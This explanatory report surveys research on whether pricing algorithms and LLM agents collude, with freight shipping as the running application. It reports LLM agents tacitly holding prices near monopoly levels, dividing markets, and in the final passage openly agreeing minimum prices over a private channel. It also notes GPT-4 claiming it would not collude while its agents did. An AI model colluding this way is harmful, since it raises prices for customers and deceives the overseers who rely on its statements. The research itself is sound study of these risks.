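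The apartment study allows a direct test of whether users of different pricing tools coordinate, because YieldStar and LRO had similar market shares until 2017. Calder-Wang and Kim found statistically significant evidence of coordination among users of the same product, but not between users of the two products. Rents also did not rise significantly where more neighbours used the competing product. The market had only two main vendors, which is about the most favourable number for alignment between products.

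Alignment between hubs remains a plausible theory. The closest empirical test so far did not support it, but that test does not rule out alignment elsewhere. The two products together covered only about a tenth of all US rentals, so each had limited power over rents and less to gain from following the other. Yardi's importance is also disputed. Ezrachi and Stucke cite a complaint alleging that Yardi priced at least twice as many apartments as RealPage, while Calder-Wang and Kim calculate that RealPage had over 95 percent of software users after buying LRO.

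### A platform that allocates slots but gives no price advice

Harrington's reasoning about what a vendor can sell applies to a platform that only allocates space on ships, although his price formulas and the $25 estimate do not apply directly. In the earlier example with three lines, two that restricted capacity together without saving any costs lost profit, while the third gained. A vendor would struggle to sell such a scheduler to one line at a time, because it mostly benefits the lines that do not buy it. Lines that set up a platform through an alliance avoid this problem because they adopt it jointly. Who commissions the scheduler, and on what terms, therefore matters more than the fact that rivals share it.

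The operator's incentives also depend on its fee. A commission on freight revenue could reward the operator for keeping space scarce, whereas a fee per container carried would reward it for filling more ships.

The feedback that Cao and Hu describe could be stronger on a slot platform than in a chatbot, because a joint schedule sets capacity for all the partners at once, which corresponds to perfect fidelity. If engineers retrained the scheduler on the partners' profits, it would compare schedules that were tight for everyone with schedules that were generous for everyone, and learn that the tight ones were more profitable. The training data would never include what one line could have earned by adding a ship alone.

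The rule for dividing the slots can also affect rates. *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) finds that the goal of an online marketplace's recommender system strongly influences prices even when sellers' own algorithms set them. In the simulations in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026), sellers' attempts to manipulate AI shopping agents hurt customers only when the platform ranked products purely by what sellers paid. Those markets differ greatly from shipping, but a shipping platform faces a similar choice. If it gave scarce slots to the lines with the highest revenue per container, a line that cut its rates would get less space next time, so the rule would automatically punish undercutting even if the platform never recommended a price.

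## Whether separate pricing algorithms learn to collude

Two shipping lines could buy their pricing software from different vendors, share no data, and still end up with high rates if each program learned from experience that undercutting is unprofitable. Research on this largely grew out of a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which simple learning programs raised prices and appeared to punish each other for price cuts. Later papers dispute what those programs had learned and whether programs in real markets could learn it fast enough to be useful.

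### Q-learning

A Q-learning program keeps a table. Each row is a situation, or state, such as the rates both lines quoted last week, and each column is a rate the program could quote now. The entry Q(s, a) estimates what the line will earn, now and later, if it quotes rate a in state s and chooses as well as it can from then on. After each period the program corrects a single entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the next state)

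The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new experience moves the estimate, and δ is the discount factor.

In the earlier example, a line earns 15 a week at the high rate and 22 when it undercuts. Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, and one line's program currently estimates the value of undercutting at 290. It undercuts, earns 22, and lands in a state whose best entry is 240 because the rival has cut its rate too. The new value is 0.85 × 290 + 0.15 × (22 + 0.95 × 240), or 284. Quoting the high rate forever is worth 15 / (1 − 0.95), or 300, so a program that has learned both values will leave its rate high. The formula contains no term for a rival or a threat, and a price war appears in the table only as a group of states with low values.

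The program usually picks the rate with the highest entry, but it must sometimes pick at random or it would never learn about the others. Calvano and colleagues reduced the chance of a random choice over time. In their main experiment, it was about 67 percent after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million. A lone Q-learning program in a stable environment will find the best policy under certain conditions. This is not guaranteed when two programs learn at once, because each one keeps changing the market that the other is learning about.

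### The 2020 experiment

The simulated market had two sellers with slightly different products and a unit cost of 1. Each could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price of 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of 1.93. The programs stored only the two prices from the previous period, which gives 225 states and, with 15 possible prices in each state, 3,375 table entries. They could not communicate and started with no information about demand.

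Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and treated learning as complete once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, this took 850,000 periods on average. The profit gain index ended between 0.7 and 0.9 across the settings they tried, and at 0.85 in the main experiment. It was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Letting a competitor enter and leave at random reduced collusion the most, but the index stayed far above the competitive level.

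To find out why neither program cut its price, the economists forced one to. For one period it charged the price that would earn it the most immediately, and then both programs went back to their learned strategies. The rival responded by cutting its own price. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54. The two prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and reduced the seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average.

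After a small forced cut, both programs went lower still before recovering. Calvano and colleagues consider this hard to explain if the prices were merely drifting back to a resting point, but natural if the programs were punishing a deviation. They also checked what happened when punishment could not work. With a discount factor of 0.35 the index fell to 0.16, and programs without any memory earned little more than the competitive profit. (The list of 15 prices can by itself produce an index of 0.12, because it does not include the exact competitive price.)

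### Whether the programs had learned a strategy

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) shows how prices can stay high simply because a program learns too little from each period. In the paper's basic market, two sellers offer identical goods at a unit cost of 2, and customers will pay up to 10. The programs give no weight to future profits, so the threat of retaliation cannot affect their prices.

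Suppose both programs charge 7 and split the customers, so that each earns 2.5. Charging 6 would win every customer and earn 4. But if a program has tried 6 only when its rival was charging 5, it sold nothing at 6, and its table still gives 6 a low value. It therefore stays at 7, and its rival may stay there for the same reason. A program that used the rival's price of 7 to calculate what 6 would have earned would correct the mistake at once. When both programs did this for every price, they quickly reached the competitive price. Even the rough information that customers buy less at higher prices lowered prices a lot.

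Real pricing software probably makes at least some of these calculations. Asker and colleagues point out that even a shopkeeper can infer from today's sales what a different price would have done. Their result weakens the case that high prices would arise by accident, but collusion remains a concern. When the programs were set to take future profits into account, prices ended up above the competitive level even with perfect calculations, though lower than without them. Part of that increase came from the prospect of lower profits after undercutting, but much of it also appeared when the programs had no memory and so could not have punished a rival for undercutting.

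Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly attribute seemingly collusive outcomes in a simulated market for operating batteries to imperfect exploration. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, argue that better algorithms might therefore increase competition. In their simulations, some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the seemingly collusive ones. Asker and colleagues are less hopeful about exploration, because extra random pricing lowered prices only a little in their experiments and would cost a real firm money.

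Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, accept that high prices can be "spurious", because programs sometimes reach them in markets where collusion is impossible. But they maintain that other programs learn genuine collusion, depending on how and how much they explore. They regard their 2020 results as genuine, and associate spurious results with programs that start with very optimistic estimates for every price. Asker and colleagues started the programs in their basic experiment that way, so the two groups disagree less than they first appear to.

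Another objection is that a rational firm might not choose to use such a program. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel treat the choice of software as a separate game. If a firm can exploit a rival's Q-learning program while that program is still learning, a rational firm will do so instead of running the same program. They also showed that a price cut, a response and a recovery can come from strategies other than a reward-punishment scheme. Establishing that collusion is stable would require checking every possible deviation, which they did for a market with only two possible prices.

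Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran such a check with all 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in Calvano and colleagues' market, stopped the learning, and confirmed that a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. They then calculated the best plan against each program's partner, including plans that keep deviating for many periods. That plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, whereas Calvano and colleagues had found that their programs gave up only about 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check allowed for only one price change at a time.

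Most pairs trained for a fixed 2 million periods, so some may not have finished learning. Five pairs trained to the original standard could still have gained 10.4 percent, but that is a small sample.

The programs also retaliated against price increases. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its partner cut its price in 94 percent of pairs, much as it did after an undercut. This alone does not refute the original interpretation, since collusive strategies can in theory punish any departure from the usual price. But the return to high prices is weaker evidence than it looked. In 89 percent of pairs, the learned strategies led back to the same prices or cycle from all 225 states, whatever had disturbed them. Programs with randomly filled tables returned to their old prices 70 percent of the time, though more slowly.

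The programs had therefore learned to make a simple undercut unprofitable, but a skilled opponent could still exploit their strategy. Simple undercuts may matter most in practice, because a shipping line cannot inspect its rival's table and calculate the best reply. Even so, a rival that learned better, or a manager willing to experiment for more than a week, could undermine the high prices.

Theory now supports the broader point that high prices can last. *Learning to Charge More* proves conditions under which Q-learning firms keep charging supracompetitive prices after they stop experimenting, and gives a lower bound on the probability that they reach those prices. The proof covers any number of firms and any finite set of prices.

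### How much depends on the partner and the software

Calvano and colleagues paired programs of the same type that had learned together. When they rematched each program with one from another session and let learning continue, the profit gain index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the exercise without further learning, and their index, which measured prices instead of profits, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The rematched programs had the same software and training procedure, so using identical algorithms was not enough to keep prices high.

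It is also unclear whether firms use programs like these. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in actual pricing. The table method also has trouble with long price lists. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with the amount of training held fixed, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.24 with 100. A shipping line that quotes freight rates to the nearest dollar has thousands of possible prices, and would need software that can generalise from one price to nearby ones.

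### Faster algorithms

Software of that kind can learn faster. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, reports that replacing the table with a neural network let programs collude sooner, although their final profits were lower. Frick used a more elaborate method, soft actor-critic, which trains one neural network to estimate how profitable each price will be and another to choose prices. What the program learns about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices, and it explores more where it is less certain. It maximises average profit instead of applying the usual discount factor, which at 0.95 per day would make profits a year away practically worthless.

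In the same two-seller market, Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. Frick tested the final strategies by forcing a one-period price cut, as in the 2020 experiment, and 36 percent of the cuts were unprofitable. In those cases, the rival responded by charging low prices for one period, and both programs then gradually raised their prices again.

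The reduction from 850,000 periods to 50,000 is large, but the evidence of collusion is weaker than in the Q-learning experiment. The profit gain index averaged about 0.3, below the benchmark of about 0.4 that Frick gives for uniform pricing. The share of unprofitable cuts also did not rise along with prices. It was already 41 percent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level and undercutting could gain little.

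The middle half of the tested cuts also changed the seller's average profit over 100 periods by only −0.002 to +0.017 percent, so a threshold at zero divides them into successes and failures that hardly differ. Frick shows more convincingly that modern programs can reach moderately high prices from which a simple undercut gains almost nothing, and that some pairs do retaliate.

A different method, proximal policy optimisation, raised the index above 0.8 in around 5,000 periods. It charged high prices whatever the rival charged, so it never punished undercutting. A rival that noticed this could undercut it and take its customers, so the result might not hold against a different program.

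All of these results come from a market with steady demand, no capacity limits and sellers who can see their rivals' prices. Frick also found that four sellers needed about 100,000 periods before punishment made a sizeable share of price cuts unprofitable.

### When programs ignore rivals' prices

A line that cannot see its rivals' confidential contract rates may have to estimate demand from its own prices and bookings alone. Suppose a line sells

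2.5 − its own price + 0.4 × its rival's price

and has no costs. The competitive price is 1.56 and the price that maximises joint profit is 2.08. If the line raises its price by 1 while its rival stands still, it loses 1 unit of sales. But if the two lines happen to raise and lower their prices together, it loses only 0.6, and it concludes that shippers are less sensitive to price than they are. The best price for a line that believes this is 2.5 / (2 × 0.6), or 2.08. Both lines can therefore arrive at the fully collusive price by misreading their own data.

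*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) examines whether this mistake would last. In its model, sellers estimate demand from noisy sales figures, choose the price that looks best for the next period, and add small random changes to keep learning. If those changes fade away, prices can settle almost anywhere between the competitive and collusive levels. When two sellers experiment the same amount, their prices end up above the competitive level in most simulations. When one experiments much more than the other, prices cluster around the competitive level.

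The seller that experiments more learns to respond correctly to its rival, while the other generally keeps losing revenue. Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more, and if they all keep doing so, prices converge to the competitive level. Sellers that include rivals' prices in their estimates do better than those that ignore these prices, and they too end up at competitive prices. Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring rivals does not reliably produce collusion.

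The model assumes that sellers look only one period ahead, which rules out retaliation. It addresses high prices caused by mistaken estimates and leaves open whether programs that look further ahead would collude. Seeing rivals' prices on a platform helps a seller avoid these mistakes, which favours competition, but it also exposes undercutting, which favours collusion.

### Evidence from petrol stations and online sellers

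The best-known field evidence on separately run algorithms comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for abrupt changes in markers of algorithmic pricing at each station, because they did not know which stations had bought the software. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software spread.

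Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station with rising margins might have more money to spend on it. The economists therefore used decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, so that conditions at any one station would have less influence on the result.

Stations without a nearby competitor did not raise their margins after adopting pricing algorithms. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Assad and colleagues' working paper reports a 28 percent increase in two-station markets where both adopted.

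This pattern makes some innocent explanations unlikely. If the software had raised margins by cutting costs or finding better prices for each station separately, stations without competitors should have gained too. Margins rose only when every competitor adopted the software, which suggests that it changed how stations competed. But the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour, so they may have misclassified some stations. Using headquarters' decisions also helps only if brands did not make other changes that raised margins when they introduced the software.

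Above all, the study cannot show how the programs set their prices. Stations may have used simple rules that involve no learning, such as matching a competitor's increase within minutes. They may also have bought their software from the same vendor, which would make this a case of a shared tool, as in the apartment rent study. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an article based on the same research, discusses collusion among adopters of one vendor's software.

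Frick reports that margins took about two years to rise and cites this as a sign that the programs were learning. At one price change an hour, two years is about 17,500 periods, roughly a third of what soft actor-critic needed and a fiftieth of what Q-learning needed. If the stations' programs did learn to collude, they probably did not start from nothing. The pace fits equally well with managers learning to use their new software, since Byrne and de Roos found that people took a similar time to coordinate petrol prices.

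Prices can also be high without collusion when some firms update them more often than others, a situation Brown and MacKay (2023) studied. According to Asker and colleagues, Brown and MacKay found that algorithms substantially change pricing patterns, and they also proposed a theory of how delegating pricing to an algorithm can commit a firm to a strategy that raises prices.

The two lines with the demand formula above show how such a commitment could work. If one line sets its rate once a week and the other responds every day, any cut by the slower line will bring a quick reply. The slower line's best rate is then 1.63 instead of 1.56, and the faster line follows at 1.58. Both earn more than they would by setting rates at the same time. The faster line charges less and earns more than the slower one, so it has no reason to slow down.

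In the German data, margins did not rise when only one of two competitors adopted the software, so these data do not support this explanation. However, the effect in the example is small, and a study could easily miss it. Differences in pricing speed can show which firm leads and which follows, but cannot by themselves distinguish this kind of commitment from collusion.

Online marketplaces could provide more evidence. Research cited by Calvano and colleagues found that more than a third of the sellers in a 2015 sample of best-selling Amazon products had automated their prices. Musolff (2022) studied online sellers, but Wu and Zeevi describe the empirical evidence on algorithmic collusion as sparse. Researchers can use marketplace records to see how quickly sellers respond to each other and whether prices rise afterwards, but without the programs or their settings, they can't tell whether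 a seller wrote the response as a rule or an algorithm learned it.

### From simulated periods to freight rates

A period has to last long enough for a new price to affect sales. For freight, a day would be a short period, and a week is more typical of the examples used so far. The table converts the average or approximate learning times into calendar time.

| | Periods | Hourly prices | Daily rates | Weekly rates |
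|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, two sellers (Calvano and colleagues) | 850,000 | 97 years | 2,300 years | 16,000 years |
| Soft actor-critic, two sellers (Frick) | 50,000 | 6 years | 137 years | 960 years |
| Soft actor-critic, four sellers (Frick) | 100,000 | 11 years | 274 years | 1,900 years |
| Proximal policy optimisation, high prices without punishment (Frick) | 5,000 | 7 months | 14 years | 96 years |

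Calvano and colleagues' programs began to earn extra profits well before they finished learning, so the first row overstates how long customers would be safe. But two lines that started with untrained programs and changed one rate a week would still not learn to collude this way soon enough to matter.

A large line sets many rates at once, which could shorten the wait considerably. If one program priced 1,200 port-to-port routes every day and applied what it learned on each to all the others, it would collect 50,000 observations in six weeks. Six weeks is a best case, because neighbouring routes share customers and surges in demand, so their results partly repeat each other, and the program would also have to wait for rivals to respond to each change. The simulations did not include this kind of pooled learning.

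Training in a simulator could remove most of the delay. One of Calvano and colleagues' sessions took a few seconds of computing time, so a line could run millions of simulated weeks before its agent quoted a real rate. The agent's performance would then depend on how closely the simulator matched the market. Asker and colleagues warn that strategies learned offline may not match how programs behave when they compete for real profits.

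The simulated rival also has to resemble the real one. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) defends self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, as a way to learn strategies that work against many opponents. The rematching experiments suggest that programs trained with one partner do not learn to collude with others. The programs in those experiments could recover with more learning, but even 20,000 further periods would take 55 years at one period per day.

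Other designs might transfer better to new opponents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite research by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which programs that remembered only their own last price continued to collude with new partners. A developer could also train an agent against many different opponents, or against a model of a particular rival built from its past rates. Such an agent might need little further learning once it entered the market.

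Joint training would avoid the problem of unfamiliar partners. If the members of an alliance, or a contractor working for them, trained the members' pricing agents against each other before putting them to use, each agent would meet the same partners in the market that it had trained with, and an alliance can keep them together for years. The simulated programs held prices highest under those conditions. If each line instead trained its agent separately against rivals it had designed itself, the agents would be more likely to start close to competitive rates.

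## Collusion among agents built on large language models

An untrained Q-learning program that set a shipping line's rates once a week would need thousands of years to learn to charge high prices. An LLM agent, whose decisions come from a large language model following written instructions, doesn't need this training. The model has already been trained on a huge body of text, including much about competition and price wars, so the agent can set a sensible price in its first week. In simulated markets, pairs of LLM agents have settled on high prices within about 200 rounds, and some groups of four have done so within 30. Thirty rounds would take about seven months if rates changed weekly, or one month if they changed daily.

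### How an LLM agent sets a price

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) introduced the agent design that several later experiments copy. In each round, the agent's software sends the model a message with the goal (long-run profit), the unit cost and a rough upper limit on the price. The message also includes both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with the notes the agent wrote in the previous round. The model replies with its reasoning, new notes for the next round and a price. It keeps no memory between messages, so the agent can learn about the market only from the price history and the notes.

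The researchers put two of these agents in Calvano and colleagues' market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The agents did not know the demand formula or that their rival was a program, and they could not send each other messages. Their instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation. The researchers also kept the agents' messages out of the model's training data, which rules out the retraining feedback in Cao and Hu's theory.

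### High prices from ordinary instructions

The main experiment used GPT-4 and consisted of 21 runs of 300 rounds with each of two instructions. Both told the agent to put long-run profit first and to explore different strategies. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", while the second added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

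Prices ended above the competitive level with both instructions. Prices were higher with the first instruction than with the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the profit gain index was about 0.55.

Agents given the first instruction also answered correctly when the researchers asked whether lower prices sell more, so the second instruction did not supply missing knowledge. Its wording seems to have changed what the agents concentrated on. The researchers also told agents to prefer profit now to profit later, which in theory makes collusion harder and should have lowered prices. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often than before. A shipping line could therefore raise its rates by editing a harmless-looking sentence, while an instruction that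 economists would expect to lower them could have no effect.

When the two sellers had different instructions, the seller with the first instruction charged more and earned less than its rival. It also charged less than it would have against a seller with the same instruction. The highest prices therefore depended on both firms wording their instructions similarly.

Asking a model whether it will collude is not enough to establish whether it will. When researchers asked GPT-4 in 2024, it answered that it would not help a seller collude, although agents running on it had already set prices close to the monopoly level.

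In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first instruction with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain index about 0.43. In the median run the price was lower, at 1.72, and the index higher, at about 0.60, so a few runs with excessive prices probably pulled the average profit down. Newer models have replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the result is unlikely to be a quirk of either, because it held for both and they were released more than two years apart.

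This market resembles freight only loosely. Each seller has unlimited capacity and sees its rival's exact price after every round, whereas a shipping line's contract rates are confidential. Prices also stayed high in tests with random changes in demand, but at typical prices those changes moved sales by only about 4 percent. Demand for container space varies far more, which makes a rival's price cut harder to interpret.

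### Fear of price wars and actual retaliation

The agents' notes from the main experiment contain 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mention a price war, and 221 of those are about avoiding one. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affected prices. They rewound each run to an early round, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both replacements erased the agent's other notes, but this cannot explain why they moved prices in opposite directions.

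Fear of price wars therefore raises prices. In a single round, the increase is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but it could grow if the agent kept writing notes expressing this fear.

Actual retaliation was weak. With the first instruction, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other typically cut by about 0.01 in the next round. If the lower price lasted, the response would grow to about 0.02. Two patient sellers who expected no more retaliation than that would settle at about 1.56 in this market, well below what the agents charged. These estimates come from ordinary price movements, and a large undercut might provoke a stronger response. But the agents seem to have kept prices high mostly because they predicted a price war in their notes, and much less because either would have fought one. A manager who tested a lower price for a few weeks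 might find that the rival barely responded.

### Unequal patience and unequal data

Real rivals rarely use identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* examines what happens when the agents differ, using the same market and an openly available version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. They told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones to count only the current round. In another pairing, one agent could see its own history but not its rival's prices. The researchers repeated the main tests five times each with GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from 2025.

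The table shows how far the average price rose above 1.47. The profit gain index is calculated here as if both sellers had charged the average price.

| | DeepSeek price | Rise | Index | GPT-5-mini price | Rise | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient, both see all prices | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 | 2.31 | 57% | 0.14 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 | 2.00 | 36% | 0.96 |
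| One cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 | 2.09 | 42% | 0.83 |

With DeepSeek, either difference between the agents cut the price rise by more than half. With GPT-5-mini, the price also fell, but it had been so far above the monopoly price that the sellers had lost most of their extra profit. The differences brought it closer to the monopoly price, which is the most profitable for the sellers, and customers still paid more than that. Differences between agents therefore reliably restrain collusion only when prices start below the monopoly level.

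If only one of two lines can see rates, that line has more to gain from undercutting, because its rival is unlikely to notice. This is roughly what happened in one run that the researchers describe in detail. The agent without data stayed at 1.60, while the other tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55, just below its rival.

A platform that showed every member's rates to all the others would remove this obstacle to collusion. In the earlier example of the two lines, if the less-informed line had noticed only one rate cut in ten, full sharing would lower its rival's threshold discount factor from 0.93 to 0.58. A platform could also treat members equally by showing none of them their rivals' rates. The experiments did not include that case, but in the theory it raises both lines' thresholds, because the protection comes from the missing data and not from the inequality.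 Unequal access can even weaken competition, as it did among the Australian petrol retailers.

Adding sellers also made collusion harder, though the paper overstates the effect. Three patient DeepSeek agents charged 2.00 on average, four charged 1.63, and five had not settled after 1,000 rounds, when the lowest price averaged 1.51. The competitive price in this market is about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five, so these prices were about 46, 23 and 15 percent above it. The paper reports increases of 36, 11 and 3 percent because it compares all of them with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The three agents had reached the monopoly price for three sellers. Large container routes often have more competitors than this, since alliance members set their rates separately.

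Pairing an LLM agent with a Q-learning program worked better. The two never settled in 1,000 rounds, and prices ended 2 percent above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8 percent above it when the program was still learning.

### Rivals that use different companies' models

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in a version of the same market and varied which company's model each seller used. The models were the cheapest offered by Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

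| Sellers' models | Profit gain index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

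The GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition, but their customers did not benefit. In most runs their prices drifted far above the monopoly level and kept moving. An investigator who looked only at profits would wrongly conclude that they were competing.

Markets that included Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run, while Claude always opened at 2.50, and both almost stopped adjusting their prices after the first 30 rounds. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers never came down from 3.00, a price so high that each earned less than half its competitive profit.

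When Gemini, the leader, shared a market with DeepSeek, it earned less. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Because of this six-cent difference, each DeepSeek seller had a profit advantage equal to 28 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. In the market with one seller of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

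The differences between single-model markets are well supported, at least between the two more collusive models and the other two. The effects of mixing models are less certain, and on average mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model ones. Lee compared seven mixtures with the single-model markets they combined, and none of the differences was statistically significant in the main test after correcting for the number of comparisons. A second test does support the finding of low prices in the four-model market. Mixing models may therefore help when every rival uses a different provider, but two rivals with different models could easily do as much harm as two with the same model.

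These agents rarely retaliated either. After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time. For Claude sellers the figure was 18 percent. If three sellers charge the monopoly price and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. The high prices lasted largely because no agent tried this, so they are not collusion in the narrower sense. A firm that replaced one of these agents with a more aggressive one could probably end the high prices.

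A market with four sellers is closer to a real shipping route than one with two, but every agent saw all four prices immediately, and none could run out of space. Lee also set each model to reason as little as possible. A shipping line that quotes thousands of dollars per container could afford a much better model, and newer models have already replaced some of the four models. Lee expects the ranking to change quickly.

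### What the agent sees and how often it decides

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) report in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the same model can compete or keep prices high, depending on how a firm sets it up. In their main market, two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one wins every customer, so the competitive price is close to cost. Most conventional learning programs ended up at that price. LLM agents that chose a new price every round, after reading the full history of both sellers' prices, kept prices well above it.

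A second design used the model only once every 25 rounds, giving it a summary of past results and asking how likely the agent should be to charge each price on a list. The software then drew prices at random using those probabilities. When two of these agents competed, their prices moved towards the competitive level. The designs differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference matters most. The summaries omit the sequence of rivals' moves, and random prices make it harder for two sellers to recognise and keep to a common price.

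The second design saves money on model use, which matters most for cheap goods. A language model query costs almost nothing compared with shipping a container, so a shipping line would have little reason to avoid the first design. A platform that streamed rivals' rates to each line would supply the detailed history that the first design uses.

In this market, both sellers could end up charging above cost even when only one could see the other's price. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent of the first design with one that gave probabilities every round and could not see its rival's prices. The first agent could hold a high price while the second learned to charge just below it. The first sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers and then raised it again.

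### Agents that choose quantities or divide markets

The experiments closest to the situation of scheduling agents are those in which firms choose quantities and the total quantity determines the price. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), LLM agents chose how much to produce and how much to invest in reducing unit costs. Each agent knew its own past decisions and profits, the total quantity and the price. A container line can get similar information from published trade volumes and price indices, though less often.

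Deshpande and Jacobson found that LLM agents produced less than the competitive quantity when they competed with each other. In the main text, they report the highest prices as twice the competitive level, but in the abstract they report a 200 percent increase, which would be three times that level. They argue that miscalculation does not explain the low output, because the agents made near-optimal choices against opponents that simply maximised their profit in each round. They also cite the agents' near-optimal investment decisions, but this is weaker evidence because investment affects only a firm's own costs and is an easier problem.

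In markets with many firms, the medium and large ones held back output while some small ones produced more than the competitive amount, much as the outsider did in the example of the three shipping lines.

The investment part is less like shipping than it sounds, because its benefits disappear after one round and it adds no capacity. It resembles a temporary fuel saving more than a new ship. The agents could also raise output as easily as they cut it, which shipping lines cannot do.

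Agents can also avoid competing by dividing markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) gave two firms two products to make. Each product's price was 100 minus half its total quantity. In the main version, one firm had unit costs of 40 for the first product and 50 for the second, and its rival had the reverse.

When the firms compete for a single round, both make both products, the price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444. If each makes only its cheaper product, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. A firm that re-entered its rival's market for one round would earn 2,000. If the rival then went back to competing in both markets, each would again earn about 1,444. Dividing the markets is therefore stable for any discount factor above 0.36, a lower threshold than in the earlier example of two lines setting rates.

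In one 50-round run, two GPT-4.1 agents divided the products completely without exchanging messages. Consumer surplus, the value customers receive beyond what they pay, fell to 73 percent of its competitive level. Full collusion would have reduced it to 67 percent. Many of the six models the researchers tested, all from 2025 or earlier, divided the markets, but only a few also limited production enough to hurt customers.

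The division also appeared when the two unit costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50, so efficient specialisation does not fully explain it. Lin and colleagues observed that agents never returned to a market they had left, and concluded that the agents expected retaliation. But the agents may have just stuck with a plan that worked, as Lee's agents did once prices had settled. Forcing one agent to re-enter a market would help distinguish the two explanations.

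In shipping, scheduling agents could do something similar by dropping calls at ports where a rival is stronger. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this was collusion, since a line has good reasons to leave a port where it is weak. The experiment omits customers who ship between many ports and may want one line to serve all of those ports.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the market-division game in *Institutional AI*, mainly to test governance rules. Without such rules, half of the 90 runs ended in what they classify as severe collusion. According to Lee's summary, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Using models from different providers is therefore no more reliable a way to limit collusion in this game than in Lee's pricing markets.

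### When agents can message each other

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reported a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which agent would serve which part of the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

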